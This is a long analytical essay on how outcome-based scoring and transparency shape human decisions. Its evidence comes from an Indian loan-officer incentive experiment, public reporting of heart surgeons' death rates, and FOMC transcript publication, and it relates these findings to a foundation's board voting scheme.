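Outcome bias is less of a problem when an organisation can pay for the result itself, as a bank can when a borrower repays. Cole, Kanz and Klapper (2015), in *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking*, tested this on just over 200 loan officers from Indian commercial banks. The typical officer was 35 and had ten years of experience. In sessions of up to an hour, each officer assessed six real applications for small-business loans of about $3,000 to $10,000. A lender had already processed the applications, so the researchers knew what had happened to each one. In every session, four loans had performed well, one had defaulted, and the lender had turned down the sixth. The officers didn't know these proportions. Altogether they made 14,675 decisions.

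The researchers assigned pay schemes at random. Low-powered pay, the baseline, rewarded an officer for approving a loan only if it performed, and paid half as much for declining one. High-powered pay offered a larger reward for a good loan but penalized the officer for a default. Origination pay rewarded every approval, whether or not the loan performed. The table gives the payments in rupees. The last three columns are calculated from these payments, counting the loan that the lender had turned down as a bad one.

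| Scheme | Approved and repaid | Approved and defaulted | Declined | Chance of repayment needed to justify approval | Pay for approving all six | Pay for six perfect decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-powered | 20 | 0 | 10 | 50% | 80 | 100 |
| High-powered | 50 | −100 | 0 | 67% | 0 | 200 |
| Origination | 20 | 20 | 0 | None | 120 | 80 |

The low-powered scheme has the same approval threshold as a right-or-wrong score, which is too low for the bank. Cole and colleagues put the lender's margin at around 30 per cent and assume the lender recovers 10 per cent of a defaulted loan. Roughly, a good loan of 100 earns 30 and a default loses 90, so the bank needs a 75 per cent chance of repayment to break even. High-powered pay brings officers' threshold closer to this and gives them a much stronger reason to read the file. Under high-powered pay, an officer who approves everything earns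 200 rupees less than one who makes no mistakes, compared with 20 rupees less under low-powered pay.

The next table gives the raw averages under each scheme, leaving out sessions with delayed pay or relaxed liability.

| | Low-powered | High-powered | Origination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications approved | 72% | 69% | 84% |
| Good loans approved | 78% | 75% | 87% |
| Defaulting loans declined | 28% | 39% | 19% |
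| All decisions correct | 64% | 64% | 65% |
| Profit per approved loan | $693 | $801 | $648 |
| Profit per application assessed | $530 | $576 | $555 |

A board that recorded only hit rates would have found almost no difference between the schemes, with origination pay slightly ahead. But officers on high-powered pay were better at telling good loans from bad. They approved 75 per cent of the good loans and 61 per cent of those that defaulted, a gap of 14 points, compared with 6 points under each of the other schemes. They were right 11 points more often about the defaults and 3 points less often about the good loans. Because there were four good loans for every default, these changes roughly cancelled out in the hit rate. The bank still gained more money from the first change than it lost from the second, because a default costs it much more than a good loan earns.

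After adjusting for differences between officers, Cole and colleagues estimate that high-powered pay added $176 to the profit on each approved loan, or nearly 3 per cent of the median loan. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about $6 to $346, so the gain is probably real but could be small. The bonuses cost much less, at most 200 rupees (about $4.50) for six applications. The profit figures exclude applications the lender had turned down, since nobody knows whether those borrowers would have repaid.

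The effect on effort is clearer. Officers could open up to ten sections of each loan file, and on average they opened about five. High-powered pay led them to open 0.4 more. In some sessions, officers had to pay 3 rupees for each section beyond the basic ones, out of an allowance they could otherwise keep. Officers on high-powered pay then spent between 0.8 and 1.2 rupees more per application, when average spending under low-powered pay was about 2 rupees. (The text of the paper describes these estimates as numbers of sections, but its later tables identify them as amounts spent.)

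Origination pay raised the approval rate by 8 percentage points. An officer who cared only about money would have approved every application, but officers on this scheme still rejected 16 per cent and did not put in measurably less effort than under low-powered pay. Cole and colleagues attribute this to concern for career and reputation, and support the explanation by comparing officers of different ages. They estimate that a 60-year-old officer opens 0.36 fewer sections than a 30-year-old. This fits Holmström's prediction that people work harder while employers are still forming an opinion of them, but it could also be that experienced officers need to read less.

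Officers also gave each applicant a credit rating from 0 to 100, which did not affect their pay. Cole and colleagues report that officers on origination pay inflated these ratings, but the evidence is weak. Inflation would be a serious problem for a bank, because it would be making bad loans that looked safe. Officers might have found fewer warning signs, or adjusted the rating to match a decision they had already made. One estimate of the inflation is 0.145 standard deviations. Another, which compares the same officers under different schemes and adjusts for differences between loans, is 0.006. Because the researchers assigned schemes at random, both methods should give similar answers on average, and the second is about twice as precise. Any average inflation was therefore probably small.

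### Why stronger incentives helped

When the stakes were higher, officers screened applications more carefully and the bank would have made more money. This is the best evidence in this group of experiments that paying people for outcomes can improve their decisions. On a simple reading of Goodhart's law, higher stakes should instead have made repayment a worse measure of an officer's judgement.

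The experiment's design probably explains much of this. The scheme's rewards and penalties roughly followed the bank's own gains and losses, so the main way for an officer to earn more was to do what the bank wanted. The design also ruled out most of the tricks open to a board member. A computer assigned the files, so nobody could choose easy ones, and officers had to approve or decline each application. They couldn't influence or dispute whether a borrower repaid, because the lender's records already showed the outcome. Their only job was to assess applications, so they had no unmeasured work to neglect.

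High-powered pay both raised the stakes and moved the approval threshold from 50 to 67 per cent, so the experiment can't show what would happen if an organisation raised the stakes on a badly chosen measure. Origination pay gives some indication, since officers approved more loans when the bank paid them simply for approving. Origination pay had no clear effect on profit in the full set of decisions, but it lowered the profit on each approved loan by an estimated $166 in the sessions where officers paid for information.

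Officers also differed a good deal in how hard they worked. Those at the 75th percentile of effort opened 45 per cent more sections than those at the 25th, while Cole and colleagues put the effect of high-powered pay at 23 per cent. This gives some support to HonoreDB's view that it matters who makes the decisions. But effort isn't accuracy, and the experiment would have been too short to rank the officers reliably by hit rate. They made about 70 decisions each on average, so luck alone would give their hit rates a standard deviation of nearly 6 percentage points.

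### Late payment and limited losses

In some sessions, officers received their bonuses after 90 days instead of immediately, and the extra effort disappeared. Officers on immediate high-powered pay spent 1.2 rupees more on information per application than those on immediate low-powered pay. When the high-powered pay was delayed, officers spent about half a rupee less than the low-powered group, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Cole and colleagues note that even patient officers may discount a late payment because they need the money now or expect to leave their employer.

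The effect of delay on profit is less certain. Estimated profit was lower when high-powered pay came late, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Delay also seemed to reduce the harm from origination pay, with the estimated loss per approved loan falling from $166 to $55. A late reward gives people less reason to work for it or to game it. If a foundation needs three years to find out whether a grant has worked, promising members more voting weight may do little to improve or distort their votes today.

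The loan officers also had *limited liability*, meaning that they could not finish a session owing money. Under high-powered pay, they otherwise lost 100 rupees for a default. Suppose an officer has earned nothing so far and the last application has an even chance of repayment. Without limited liability, approving it would lose the officer 25 rupees on average. With limited liability, the officer gains 50 rupees if the borrower repays and loses nothing otherwise, and so has a reason to approve it.

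To remove this temptation, the researchers gave some officers 200 rupees at the start, enough to cover the worst possible result. These officers seemed to put in more effort and approve fewer loans, but neither difference was statistically significant, and profit changed little. Cole and colleagues conclude that limited liability makes performance pay less effective, but the evidence for this is much weaker than for the effect of delay.

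Vote weights have a similar limit. A member's weight under HonoreDB's formula can't fall below zero, so someone whose record is already very poor has little to lose by backing a friend's hopeless application.

### Answering for results or for reasoning

Organisations can hold people responsible without paying them. The National Academies' *Intelligence Analysis* (2011) defines accountability by who must answer to whom, for what, under which ground rules and with what consequences. Under *outcome accountability*, people answer for results, as when a foundation scores its members' votes by what happened. Under *process accountability*, they answer for how they reached the decision, as when a foundation asks members to explain their reasons.

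Karen Siegel-Jacobs and Frank Yates compared accountability for procedure with accountability for outcomes in *Effects of Procedural and Outcome Accountability on Judgment Quality* (1996). People who expected to explain their procedure gave better calibrated probabilities. The only effect of answering for outcomes was to make judgements noisier. Someone might, for instance, give one applicant a 60 per cent chance and a very similar one 80 per cent. For years, research of this kind suggested that organisations should hold people accountable for their reasoning and not for their results.

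*Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) reports a different result from a much longer experiment. The researchers randomly assigned more than a thousand people in a ten-month forecasting tournament to be held accountable for their process, their outcomes, both or neither. They measured accuracy by how far the forecasters' stated probabilities were from what happened. Forecasters who were held accountable were more accurate than those who were not. Those accountable for outcomes were more accurate than those accountable for process, and the gap grew over time.

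The length of the tournament may explain the difference. In a short experiment, people told to get good results have little chance to find out which of their methods work, so they can only try harder or try something new. Over ten months, they can learn from how events turn out. Members of a board whose grants take years to succeed or fail may be closer to the people in the short experiment, however long they serve, because they rarely find out whether they were right.

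Process accountability also had an advantage in the tournament, because it led forecasters to share knowledge more effectively, which improved other people's accuracy. Combining it with outcome accountability preserved some of the benefits of both. Sharing knowledge can reduce a person's influence under a scheme that gives people power according to how they compare with their colleagues. Under HonoreDB's formula, for example, Alice holds about 64 per cent of the weight that she and Bob have between them. If she taught Bob everything she knows and his hit rate rose to match hers, the foundation would have two excellent judges, but her share would fall to half.

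*Accountability Systems and Group Norms* (Patil, Tetlock and Mellers, 2017) distinguishes two errors that accountability might encourage: following the rules too closely and straying too far from them. A member who must justify every vote to colleagues may choose whatever is easiest to justify, while one who answers only for results may ignore a sound rule on a hunch. Which error does more harm depends on how good the rules are. A bank with decades of repayment data can probably trust its rules more than a foundation that funds new kinds of research can trust its own.

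### Open and secret committees in the laboratory

Loan officers and forecasters can be scored one at a time, but board members talk to one another before they vote. *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation* (2018), by Sebastian Fehrler and Niall Hughes, tests a model of committee members who want to appear competent. Members receive private information, which is more accurate for more competent members, and then discuss the decision and vote. The experiment compared committees under different levels of openness, from secret proceedings to ones in which outsiders could see what each member did.

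Openness made the committees worse at combining what their members knew, both in the discussion and in the vote. Open and secret committees had sharply different error rates, largely as the model had predicted. But members of the open committees revealed more of their information than they would have if they had cared only about their own interests as the model defines them.

An example shows how being watched can make joint decisions worse. Suppose Alice's information about an application is right 95 per cent of the time and Bob's is right 55 per cent of the time. If nobody is watching, Bob can admit that he is mostly guessing, so they follow Alice and are right 95 per cent of the time. If outsiders are watching, Bob may prefer to sound as certain as she does. If the two then can't tell whose information is better, and toss a coin whenever they disagree, they will be right only 75 per cent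 of the time.

This is a problem for the foundation, because secrecy helps the committee decide well but prevents outsiders from learning who its best members are. Recording each member's opinion before the discussion would not fully solve it, because Bob would then have a reason to defend his first opinion, or at least to hide how little it was based on. How strong that reason is depends on who sees the record.

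The laboratory result also has limited scope, because the researchers decided how much each participant knew and the participants had no colleagues to face the next day. Members of a real board often know who understands accounts, so Bob might gain nothing by pretending.

### From one-hour sessions to ten-year records

A long record averages out luck but not a bias that always pushes in the same direction. If a jury marks down reasonable decisions because they failed, a member who takes good risks will lose a little credit for nearly every failure. The outcome-bias experiments are therefore relevant to long records, even though each experiment was short, if real juries have the same bias as the students and online participants.

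The loan-officer experiment is harder to extend because each session was paid separately. Approving a bad loan on Monday didn't affect an officer's pay at the next session, so no officer had an average to protect. An officer on high-powered pay would do well to approve a loan with a 75 per cent chance of repayment, a risk that Alice would refuse in order to protect her hit rate. The experiment can't show whether officers would become more cautious as their records improved.

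The officers also had little opportunity to learn how to game the system, because the design left few useful tricks to discover. Their accuracy and profits did not improve over as many as 15 sessions, which suggests that they found none. On a real board, one member might notice after several years that abstaining is safe, and others might start doing the same. Cole and colleagues also warn that a laboratory experiment may understate career concerns, because nobody's promotion depends on the result.

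Researchers could test whether loan officers give up profitable loans to protect a good record. They could carry each officer's hit rate from one session to the next, base part of the officer's pay or influence on it, and let officers skip files. Most rejected loans would go unjudged, as happens in real life. Researchers could then compare these officers with others whose scores reset every session.

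## Surgeons judged by their patients' deaths

The Indian loan officers had to decide on every file, and no career depended on the results. Heart surgeons in New York and Pennsylvania can decline a patient, and since the early 1990s both states have published the death rates of surgeons' patients. Each operation is like a yes vote that is later scored in public. A patient the surgeon turns away is like a rejected application, and stays out of the surgeon's figures whatever happens next. The comparison is imperfect because the surgeon also performs the operation, so the death rate reflects technical skill as well as judgement about whom to treat.

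### What the states published

A coronary bypass operation uses a blood vessel from elsewhere in the body to carry blood round a blocked heart artery. New York ordered public reporting of heart surgery results in 1989, after official data had shown large differences in performance (Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues, 2026, *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery*). Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) report in *Is More Information Better?* that the state published each hospital's death rate for bypass patients in December 1990, and rates for individual surgeons soon afterwards. Pennsylvania began publishing both in November 1992. During the 1990s New York added angioplasty, in which a cardiologist opens the artery from inside with a small balloon.

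Raw death rates would be unfair to surgeons who take the sickest patients, so both states used risk adjustment. Statisticians use data on all the state's bypass patients to estimate how the chance of dying depends on age, other illnesses and other factors. They add up the estimated chances for one surgeon's patients to get the number of deaths expected if the surgeon is average. The adjusted rate is actual deaths divided by expected deaths, multiplied by the state's average death rate.

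If a surgeon operates on 100 people with a 1 per cent risk of dying and 100 with a 5 per cent risk, the expected number of deaths is 1 + 5 = 6. If six patients die, the surgeon's raw death rate is 3 per cent, which looks bad in a state where the average is 2 per cent. But the adjusted rate is 2 per cent, the same as the average, because the surgeon had as many deaths as expected.

Risk adjustment can't remove luck. *Comparing the Impact of Online Ratings and Report Cards on Patient Choice* explains that Pennsylvania grades every surgeon with at least 30 bypass operations in the reporting period by whether the surgeon's death rate was higher than expected, as expected or lower. If each of 30 patients has a 2 per cent risk of dying, an average surgeon has a 12 per cent chance of losing two or more, which is a death rate more than three times the average. A sensible grading scheme therefore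 has to rate nearly every surgeon "as expected". Mount Sinai, a New York hospital, says in *Cardiac Surgery Reporting in NY State* that in every reporting cycle the death rates of almost all hospitals and surgeons are statistically indistinguishable.

### What the surgeon knows and the model doesn't

A statistical model can adjust only for recorded information. Dranove and colleagues give the example of diabetes. A database may correctly record that two patients have it, but the surgeon who examines them can see that one has a much more severe case.

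Suppose the model gives a group of patients a 6 per cent risk, but half of them really have a 3 per cent risk and half a 9 per cent risk, and surgeons can tell which are which. A surgeon who accepts only the lower-risk patients will have half as many deaths as expected, while an equally skilled surgeon who accepts only the higher-risk patients will have one and a half times as many as expected. The published figures will make the first surgeon look three times as safe as the second.

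Surgeons would have reasons to avoid sick patients even if the model were right on average. Risky operations have less predictable results, so each one adds more luck to a surgeon's record. Dranove and colleagues argue that a few unlucky deaths can put a surgeon at the bottom of the rankings and ruin their reputation, while equally good luck helps less. Weak surgeons have a further motive. If skill matters most with very sick patients, a weak surgeon who treats only healthy ones will have results almost as good as anyone's. Board members who abstain on difficult applications benefit in much the same way.

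### A 41 per cent fall in deaths

The early results from New York were encouraging. In the most influential study, summarised by Leivaditis and colleagues, Edward Hannan and colleagues found that the risk-adjusted death rate among bypass patients fell 41 per cent, from 4.17 per cent in 1989 to 2.45 per cent in 1992. The best, middle and worst thirds of providers all improved.

Publication might plausibly have saved lives. A hospital that learns that twice as many of its patients die as at neighbouring hospitals has a good reason to find out why. Dranove and colleagues cite evidence that some poorly rated hospitals changed how they cared for patients, and that highly rated hospitals and surgeons gained market share.

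But deaths from bypass surgery also fell significantly in states that published nothing, as Mount Sinai points out, so reporting can't explain the whole decline. These figures also cover only people who had the operation, so they could fall even as more patients die overall. Suppose 1,000 people need a bypass, and the model gives each of them a 3.8 per cent risk of dying after surgery. In fact 900 have a 2 per cent risk and 100 have a 20 per cent risk, and surgeons can tell them apart. Without surgery, 40 of those 100 would die. If surgeons operate on everyone, 18 + 20 = 38 people die, and the death rate after surgery is 3.8 per cent. If they refuse the 100 sickest, the death rate after surgery drops to 2 per cent, but 18 + 40 = 58 people die. The model can't correct for this because it still gives each of the remaining 900 patients a 3.8 per cent risk.

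To find out whether this happened, researchers needed to follow the people who might have had surgery, including those who didn't.

### Following everyone who had a heart attack

Dranove and colleagues did this with records from Medicare, the American public insurance scheme for older people. The records covered nearly all elderly patients in the country who entered hospital with a new heart attack or for a bypass between 1987 and 1994, about 1.77 million heart attack patients and 970,000 bypass patients.

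The heart attack patients are the important group because surgeons can choose whom to operate on but not who has a heart attack, and an ambulance usually takes the patient to a nearby hospital whatever its ratings. In 1994, about one in six elderly heart attack patients had a bypass within a year, so a change in surgeons' habits should show up in the group as a whole.

The researchers compared the change in New York and Pennsylvania after reporting began with the change over the same years in all other states. This method, called difference-in-differences, cancels out anything that affected the whole country equally, such as better drugs. It assumes that the two groups of states would have followed the same trend without reporting. As a check, the researchers repeated the analysis, comparing the two states only with neighbouring Connecticut, Maryland and New Jersey.

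The researchers measured how ill patients were by the amount spent on their hospital care in the year before. Between 1990 and 1994, this figure fell by 7 per cent for bypass patients in New York and Pennsylvania. It fell by 1.6 per cent in the three neighbouring states and hardly changed in the rest of the country. For heart attack patients, it rose by between 8 and 10 per cent everywhere. So the patients whom surgeons chose for bypasses in the two reporting states had become healthier compared with those elsewhere, though heart attack patients had not. After adjusting for other differences between hospitals, the researchers estimated that the illness of bypass patients had declined by between 3.7 and 5.3 per cent.

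Reporting also had a benefit. Sicker heart attack patients became more likely to go to teaching hospitals, which may be better equipped for difficult cases. In the two states, the average severity of heart attack patients' illness rose by about 15 per cent more at teaching hospitals than at others. Bypass patients at other hospitals became healthier by 11 to 19 per cent, depending on the measure, while those at teaching hospitals stayed about as ill as before. This would happen if patients used the reports to find good hospitals, or if other hospitals sent their difficult cases away.

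The table shows what happened to heart attack patients in the year after they entered hospital. It separates those who had been in hospital in the year before that, whom the researchers count as sicker, from those who had not. The figures are changes compared with all other states, in percentage points except for spending. The researchers assume that reporting took effect in 1991 in New York and 1993 in Pennsylvania.

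| Within a year of the heart attack | Healthier patients | Sicker patients |
|---|---|---|
| Had a bypass | +0.8 | +0.2 |
| Had an angioplasty | −1.7 | −1.5 |
| Returned to hospital with heart failure | −0.2 | +2.1 |
| Returned to hospital with another heart attack | −0.2 | +0.4 |
| Died | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| Hospital spending | +2.9% | +6.2% |

Surgeons did more bypasses, but only on healthier patients, who gained very little from them. Sicker patients had fewer angioplasties and no clear increase in bypasses to make up for the drop. Treatment also came later. Within a day of admission, the share of heart attack patients who had a bypass fell by 0.8 points, and the share who had an angioplasty fell by 2.2 points.

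The effect on deaths is uncertain. The increases in the table could be due to chance, but the estimate for sicker patients is 0.8 points and statistically significant if we assume that reporting took effect in both states in 1993, when New York's reports by surgeon were also available.

When Dranove and colleagues looked only at people who had a bypass, as earlier research had done, deaths within a year fell by about one percentage point more in the reporting states than elsewhere. An earlier study of New York had found a similar improvement of 0.7 points in deaths within 30 days. But the results were worrying when Dranove and colleagues used the same Medicare records to study people who might have had surgery. They concluded that the apparent gain came from operating on healthier patients, and that in the short run the reports did more harm than good.

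### How much weight the study can bear

The evidence that surgeons selected their patients is strong because it comes from a clear contrast between two groups in the same hospitals. Sicker patients did worse after the reports. They should have done better if surgeons had been operating on too many very sick people and the reports had corrected this.

The size of the harm is harder to believe. Among every 100 sicker patients, about 1.5 fewer had an angioplasty and 2.1 more were readmitted with heart failure. The missing angioplasties can't explain the whole increase, even if each one would have prevented a readmission. Dranove and colleagues suggest that delays and other, unmeasured changes in care caused the rest, which is possible. But with only two reporting states, an unrelated change in those states could also have contributed. When the researchers compared the two states only with their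 neighbours, the increase in heart failure was smaller but remained, and the rise in spending was no longer statistically significant.

Their measure of illness is also crude, since about 70 per cent of heart attack patients had spent nothing on hospital care in the year before. Their data end in 1994 and cover at most the first four years of reporting, so they would miss most of the slower changes. Dranove and colleagues acknowledge that, over a longer period, poor surgeons might give up bypass surgery and others might improve.

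The researchers also suggested reporting deaths by illness instead of by operation. If a hospital's score covered everyone who arrived with a heart attack, turning patients away from surgery would no longer improve it. California and Wisconsin had reports of this kind, and the researchers found no robust sign that surgeons there had changed whom they treated. This is weak evidence for the idea, because those reports used cruder data and may have had little influence. A foundation would find the method harder to copy because it often never hears of a rejected applicant again, while a hospital can usually find out whether an untreated patient died.

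### What doctors say they do

Other researchers simply asked doctors whether the reports had changed their decisions. In a 1996 survey by Schneider and Epstein, 63 per cent of heart surgeons said they had become less willing to operate on severely ill patients who needed a bypass. Among cardiologists, who refer patients to surgeons, 59 per cent said it had become harder to find a surgeon for such patients. (Dranove and colleagues describe the surgeons as accepting only healthier patients, which is a stronger claim than the surgeons made.)

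*The influence of public reporting of outcome data on medical decision making* (Narins and colleagues, 2005) reported an anonymous survey of the New York cardiologists named in the state's latest angioplasty report. Of those who replied, 79 per cent agreed that the published death rates had sometimes influenced whether they performed an angioplasty, and 83 per cent thought that some patients who might benefit were not getting the procedure because of the reports. Another question found that 85 per cent thought the risk adjustment was not good enough to avoid punishing doctors who took riskier cases, and if they were right, doctors had good reason to be careful about taking them.

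Surveys are weaker evidence than records of treatment. A doctor who resents the reports can say they harm patients as a way of objecting to them, and one who turned away a single patient in ten years could truthfully say that the reports had "sometimes" influenced a decision. The answers don't show how many patients went without treatment or whether those patients were worse off. Surveys could also understate the effect, since doctors may not want to admit, even to themselves, that they put their reputations ahead of a patient. Narins told HealthDay, in *Some Doctors Avoid Heart Procedure for Risky Patients*, that no physician would openly refuse a patient because it might look bad, but that the thought might still influence the decision.

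Missing replies are less of a problem here than in many surveys. Narins and colleagues heard from 120 of 186 cardiologists. Even if the other 66 would all have denied being influenced, about half of all the cardiologists in the report would still have admitted it.

Leivaditis and colleagues describe a survey that asked New York surgeons to compare a high-risk bypass patient with an equally high-risk patient who had a torn aorta, the body's main artery. The state published deaths from bypass surgery but not from repairs of a torn aorta, and 66 per cent of the surgeons said they would be less likely to operate on the bypass patient. Comparing patients with the same risk helps to separate the effect of publication from ordinary caution, but not completely, because a torn aorta is often fatal without immediate surgery and a surgeon may feel there is no alternative to operating.

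Cardiologists in the 1996 survey also said that the reports had little influence on where they sent patients. If that is true, better-informed choice is less likely to explain why sicker patients moved to teaching hospitals. Refusals at other hospitals may have been a bigger reason.

### Leaving the sickest patients out

If the reports made doctors avoid the sickest patients, a state could stop counting those patients. New York tried this with cardiogenic shock, in which a damaged heart can no longer pump enough blood to the body. Zimmet, in *The Double-edged Sword of Public Mortality Reporting*, gives typical death rates of about 0.6 per cent after a planned angioplasty and over 40 per cent when the patient is in shock. Even if the risk adjustment were perfect, one patient in shock would add as much luck to a cardiologist's record as about 40 planned cases. (The variance is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24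 for the patient in shock and 0.006 × 0.994 = 0.006 for a planned case.)

Cardiologists seemed to be responding to this. HealthDay reported on Resnic and Welt's analysis, which found that angioplasty for patients in shock fell by 30 per cent in New York between 1997 and 2003. In Massachusetts, which had also introduced reporting, it fell by 43 per cent between 2003 and 2005.

New York excluded patients in shock from its published angioplasty figures as an experiment in 2006 and made the change permanent in 2008. Zimmet summarises McCabe and colleagues' comparison of the years before and after. The share of heart attack patients in shock who had an angioplasty rose from 30.5 to 39.7 per cent, and the share who died in hospital fell from 47.1 to 35.5 per cent. After adjusting for differences between patients, angioplasty became 28 per cent more likely in New York and only 9 per cent more likely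 in four comparison states. Healio's *Change in public reporting standards may lead to greater use of PCI* (2016) reports that deaths also fell significantly faster in New York than elsewhere.

A second study of the same change makes its apparent success less certain. Bangalore, Guo and colleagues (2016), in *Rates of Invasive Management of Cardiogenic Shock in New York*, matched patients in New York with similar patients in Michigan, which did not publish results. Angioplasty rose from 31.1 to 40.7 per cent in New York, while in Michigan it rose from 41.2 to 57.8 per cent. The gap between the states widened from 10 to 17 percentage points. New York might therefore have seen the same increase without changing its rules. The results were similar when they used New Jersey or California instead of Michigan.

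The choice of comparison states could explain part of the disagreement. McCabe and colleagues included Massachusetts, where cardiologists had recently become subject to reporting as well. If this made them more cautious, it would have held down the comparison group's average and made New York's increase look larger.

The exclusion also gave doctors a reason to show that their patients were in shock. Patients were left out of the figures only if they met a fairly strict definition of shock, and one way to show this was to pass a tube into the right side of the heart and measure the pressure. Bangalore and colleagues found that doctors did this to significantly more patients in shock after the rule changed, although its use in heart attack patients generally was declining. Some of those tests may have helped the patient, but doctors may have done others mainly to protect their own records.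 If the H Foundation left "speculative" projects out of its hit rates, members would have a similar reason to argue that any doubtful project they supported was speculative.

In 2010 New York also began to exclude some patients who were in a coma after their hearts had stopped. *Management of Patients With Cardiac Arrest Complicating Myocardial Infarction in New York* (Strom, McCabe and Waldo, 2017) examined the effect among 26,379 heart attack patients with cardiac arrest, 5,619 of them in New York. Before the change, these patients were 21 per cent less likely to have an angioplasty in New York than in the comparison states. Afterwards they were 18 per cent less likely, but the shift from 21 to 18 per cent could easily be due to chance. There was no clear effect on deaths in hospital either.

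Doctors may have remained cautious because the exclusion covered only some patients, or because they didn't trust the state to apply it. Or New York's cardiologists may have been more cautious than others for reasons unrelated to reporting, in which case changing the reports would make no difference. A study that compares states at one time can't show which explanation is right. The American College of Cardiology's *Public Reporting and Outcomes in Acute MI* (2015) describes research in which heart attack patients in reporting states were less likely to have an angioplasty, especially if they were old or very ill, but warns that the research can't prove reporting was the cause.

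The cardiologist Daniel Blumenthal had led a survey of cardiologists in several states. In BIDMC's *How do public 'report cards' affect physicians' treatment decisions?* (2018), he said that reporting programmes still encouraged doctors to avoid risk despite the exclusions.

### The evidence since 2020

In a review published in August 2026, Leivaditis and colleagues cautiously favour reporting. They find modest improvements in some results, and call the avoidance of risky patients the most consistently documented side effect. But they did not formally assess the quality of the studies they included, and they cite Hannan's 41 per cent fall as leading evidence that reporting works, so their conclusion is open to the old objection about patients who never had surgery. In a 2019 editorial, *Public reporting of PCI operator outcomes*, Kelham, Wragg and Jones similarly say that reviews and meta-analyses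 are mostly positive and suggest reporting may reduce deaths, but that the studies differ too much for a firm conclusion.

Delay also makes the reports less useful. In *Relevance of Cardiac Surgery Outcome Reporting 3 Years Later*, Mori, Shahian and colleagues (2020) note that reports in New York and California often describe operations from several years before. A patient who picks a surgeon from a new report may be relying on the record of a team that has since changed. The surgeon must decide now whether to risk a death that will become public in three years. The loan officers stopped making an extra effort when their bonuses came 90 days late, but surgeons evidently care about their reputations over a much longer period.

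South Korea reports on how hospitals treat an illness, heart attacks, which is closer to what Dranove and colleagues recommended. According to *Public Reporting on the Quality of Care*, a 2022 study, more patients received timely treatment after reporting began, but deaths from the type of heart attack that most urgently needs it did not change. Hospitals can treat more patients promptly without turning anyone away. But prompt treatment is only a proxy for survival, and this result suggests that hospitals can improve the proxy without much effect on survival.

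Another option is to score hospitals instead of individual surgeons. The Society of Thoracic Surgeons, an American professional body, gives its public star ratings to hospitals and surgical programmes, while Britain still publishes results for named surgeons. In *UK Trainee Cardiothoracic Surgeons’ Perceptions of Public Outcome Reporting in Surgery*, 24 of 44 trainees opposed publishing death rates for individual surgeons, but 39 supported publishing them for hospitals. Only 17 per cent of the trainees who received the survey replied, and surgeons have an obvious interest in whether their own results are published.

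Hospital figures cover more operations than a single surgeon's, so luck matters less, and one death does less damage to any one surgeon's reputation. A hospital can still refuse difficult patients as a matter of policy. The H Foundation could likewise publish the record of the whole board instead of each member's. Alice would then have less reason to protect her own hit rate, but readers could no longer tell whether she or Bob is the better judge.

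## Committees, banks and funds that record who was right

People can disagree for years about whether an interest rate was too high or an investment was sound, whereas a patient's death is easy to count. Few institutions keep a tally of which such decisions were right or wrong, but several record what each person thought and let it affect their standing. A central bank publishes what its committee members say, and a commercial bank compares its loan officers' opinions with those of their successors. Bridgewater, an investment firm, goes further and gives some people's votes more weight.

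### A committee learns that it was on the record

The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) sets American interest rates. At full strength, its 19 members are the seven governors based in Washington and the presidents of the 12 regional Federal Reserve Banks. Twelve members vote at any one time. Staff had taped the meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes. Most members believed that only the minutes survived, but the staff had also kept typed transcripts. In October 1993, under pressure from Congress, Chair Alan Greenspan revealed that the transcripts existed. The Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish the old transcripts five years after each meeting, and members could safely assume that it would publish future ones on the same schedule.

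Greenspan had argued to Congress against publishing the record. He said committee members tested many half-formed ideas on one another, and that the record would become "a sterile set of bland pronouncements" if they had to worry about publication.

Outsiders could already see the votes but learned little from them, because nearly all were unanimous or close to it. According to the University of Texas at Austin's *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (2025), members disagree persistently about how many jobs must be lost to bring inflation down, yet the committee often appears united in public, partly because the chair is so powerful.

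The economist Ellen Meade therefore read the transcripts for 1989 to 1997 and noted whether each member accepted Greenspan's proposed interest rate or wanted a higher or lower one. She recorded 1,205 such positions and found much more dissent in the discussion than in the votes. Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, used data on the committee's deliberations to test a model of members with career concerns, and found that members became less inclined to voice disagreement with the chair once they knew the public would read the transcripts.

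Other changes weaken this comparison of the years before and after 1993. The Clinton administration appointed governors with more academic backgrounds. In 1993 the economist John Taylor published a simple formula for setting interest rates, which may have made discussions of rates at every central bank narrower and more technical.

### More figures and fewer questions

In *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018) tried to isolate the effect of publishing the FOMC's deliberations. They expected members to prepare more carefully because outsiders would eventually see how well informed they were. But they also expected members who were unsure of their own ability to become more reluctant to stand out. Andrea Prat also devised the model in which an expert ignores useful information because the employer is watching.

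The structure of the meetings helps distinguish these effects. Members first took turns describing the state of the economy, mostly from material they had prepared over several weeks. Greenspan then proposed a policy and the others responded, with less chance to prepare. Better preparation should show up mainly in the economic discussion, and conformity mainly in the policy discussion.

Hansen and colleagues studied the 19 members who were serving when the news broke, over the four years before and the four years after. They counted words, questions and numbers, and used a program to group words that tend to occur together into 40 topics. To remove the effects of anything that influenced the whole committee, they compared newer members with more experienced ones, because newcomers should have stronger career concerns.

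The table's "newcomers" columns show how much more or less a member's behaviour changed than that of a colleague with 20 more years of experience. All figures are percentages of the average before November 1993.

| | Economic discussion: everyone | Economic discussion: newcomers | Policy discussion: everyone | Policy discussion: newcomers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statements made | No clear change | No clear difference | −16% | −34% |
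| Questions asked | No clear change | No clear difference | −29% | −52% |
| Numbers quoted | +53% | +48% | +45% | +78% |
| Predicted agreement with Greenspan | Not measured | Not measured | No clear change | +3.5% |

In the policy discussion, members spoke 30 per cent more words but made fewer separate statements, so they were giving longer speeches and conversing less. The Federal Reserve began lightly editing the transcripts after 1993, which may have removed some short interruptions. But the editing can't easily explain why newcomers changed more than veterans at the same meetings.

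Newcomers also raised a wider range of topics than their colleagues in the economic discussion and a narrower range in the policy discussion, as one would expect if they prepared more and then avoided arguments.

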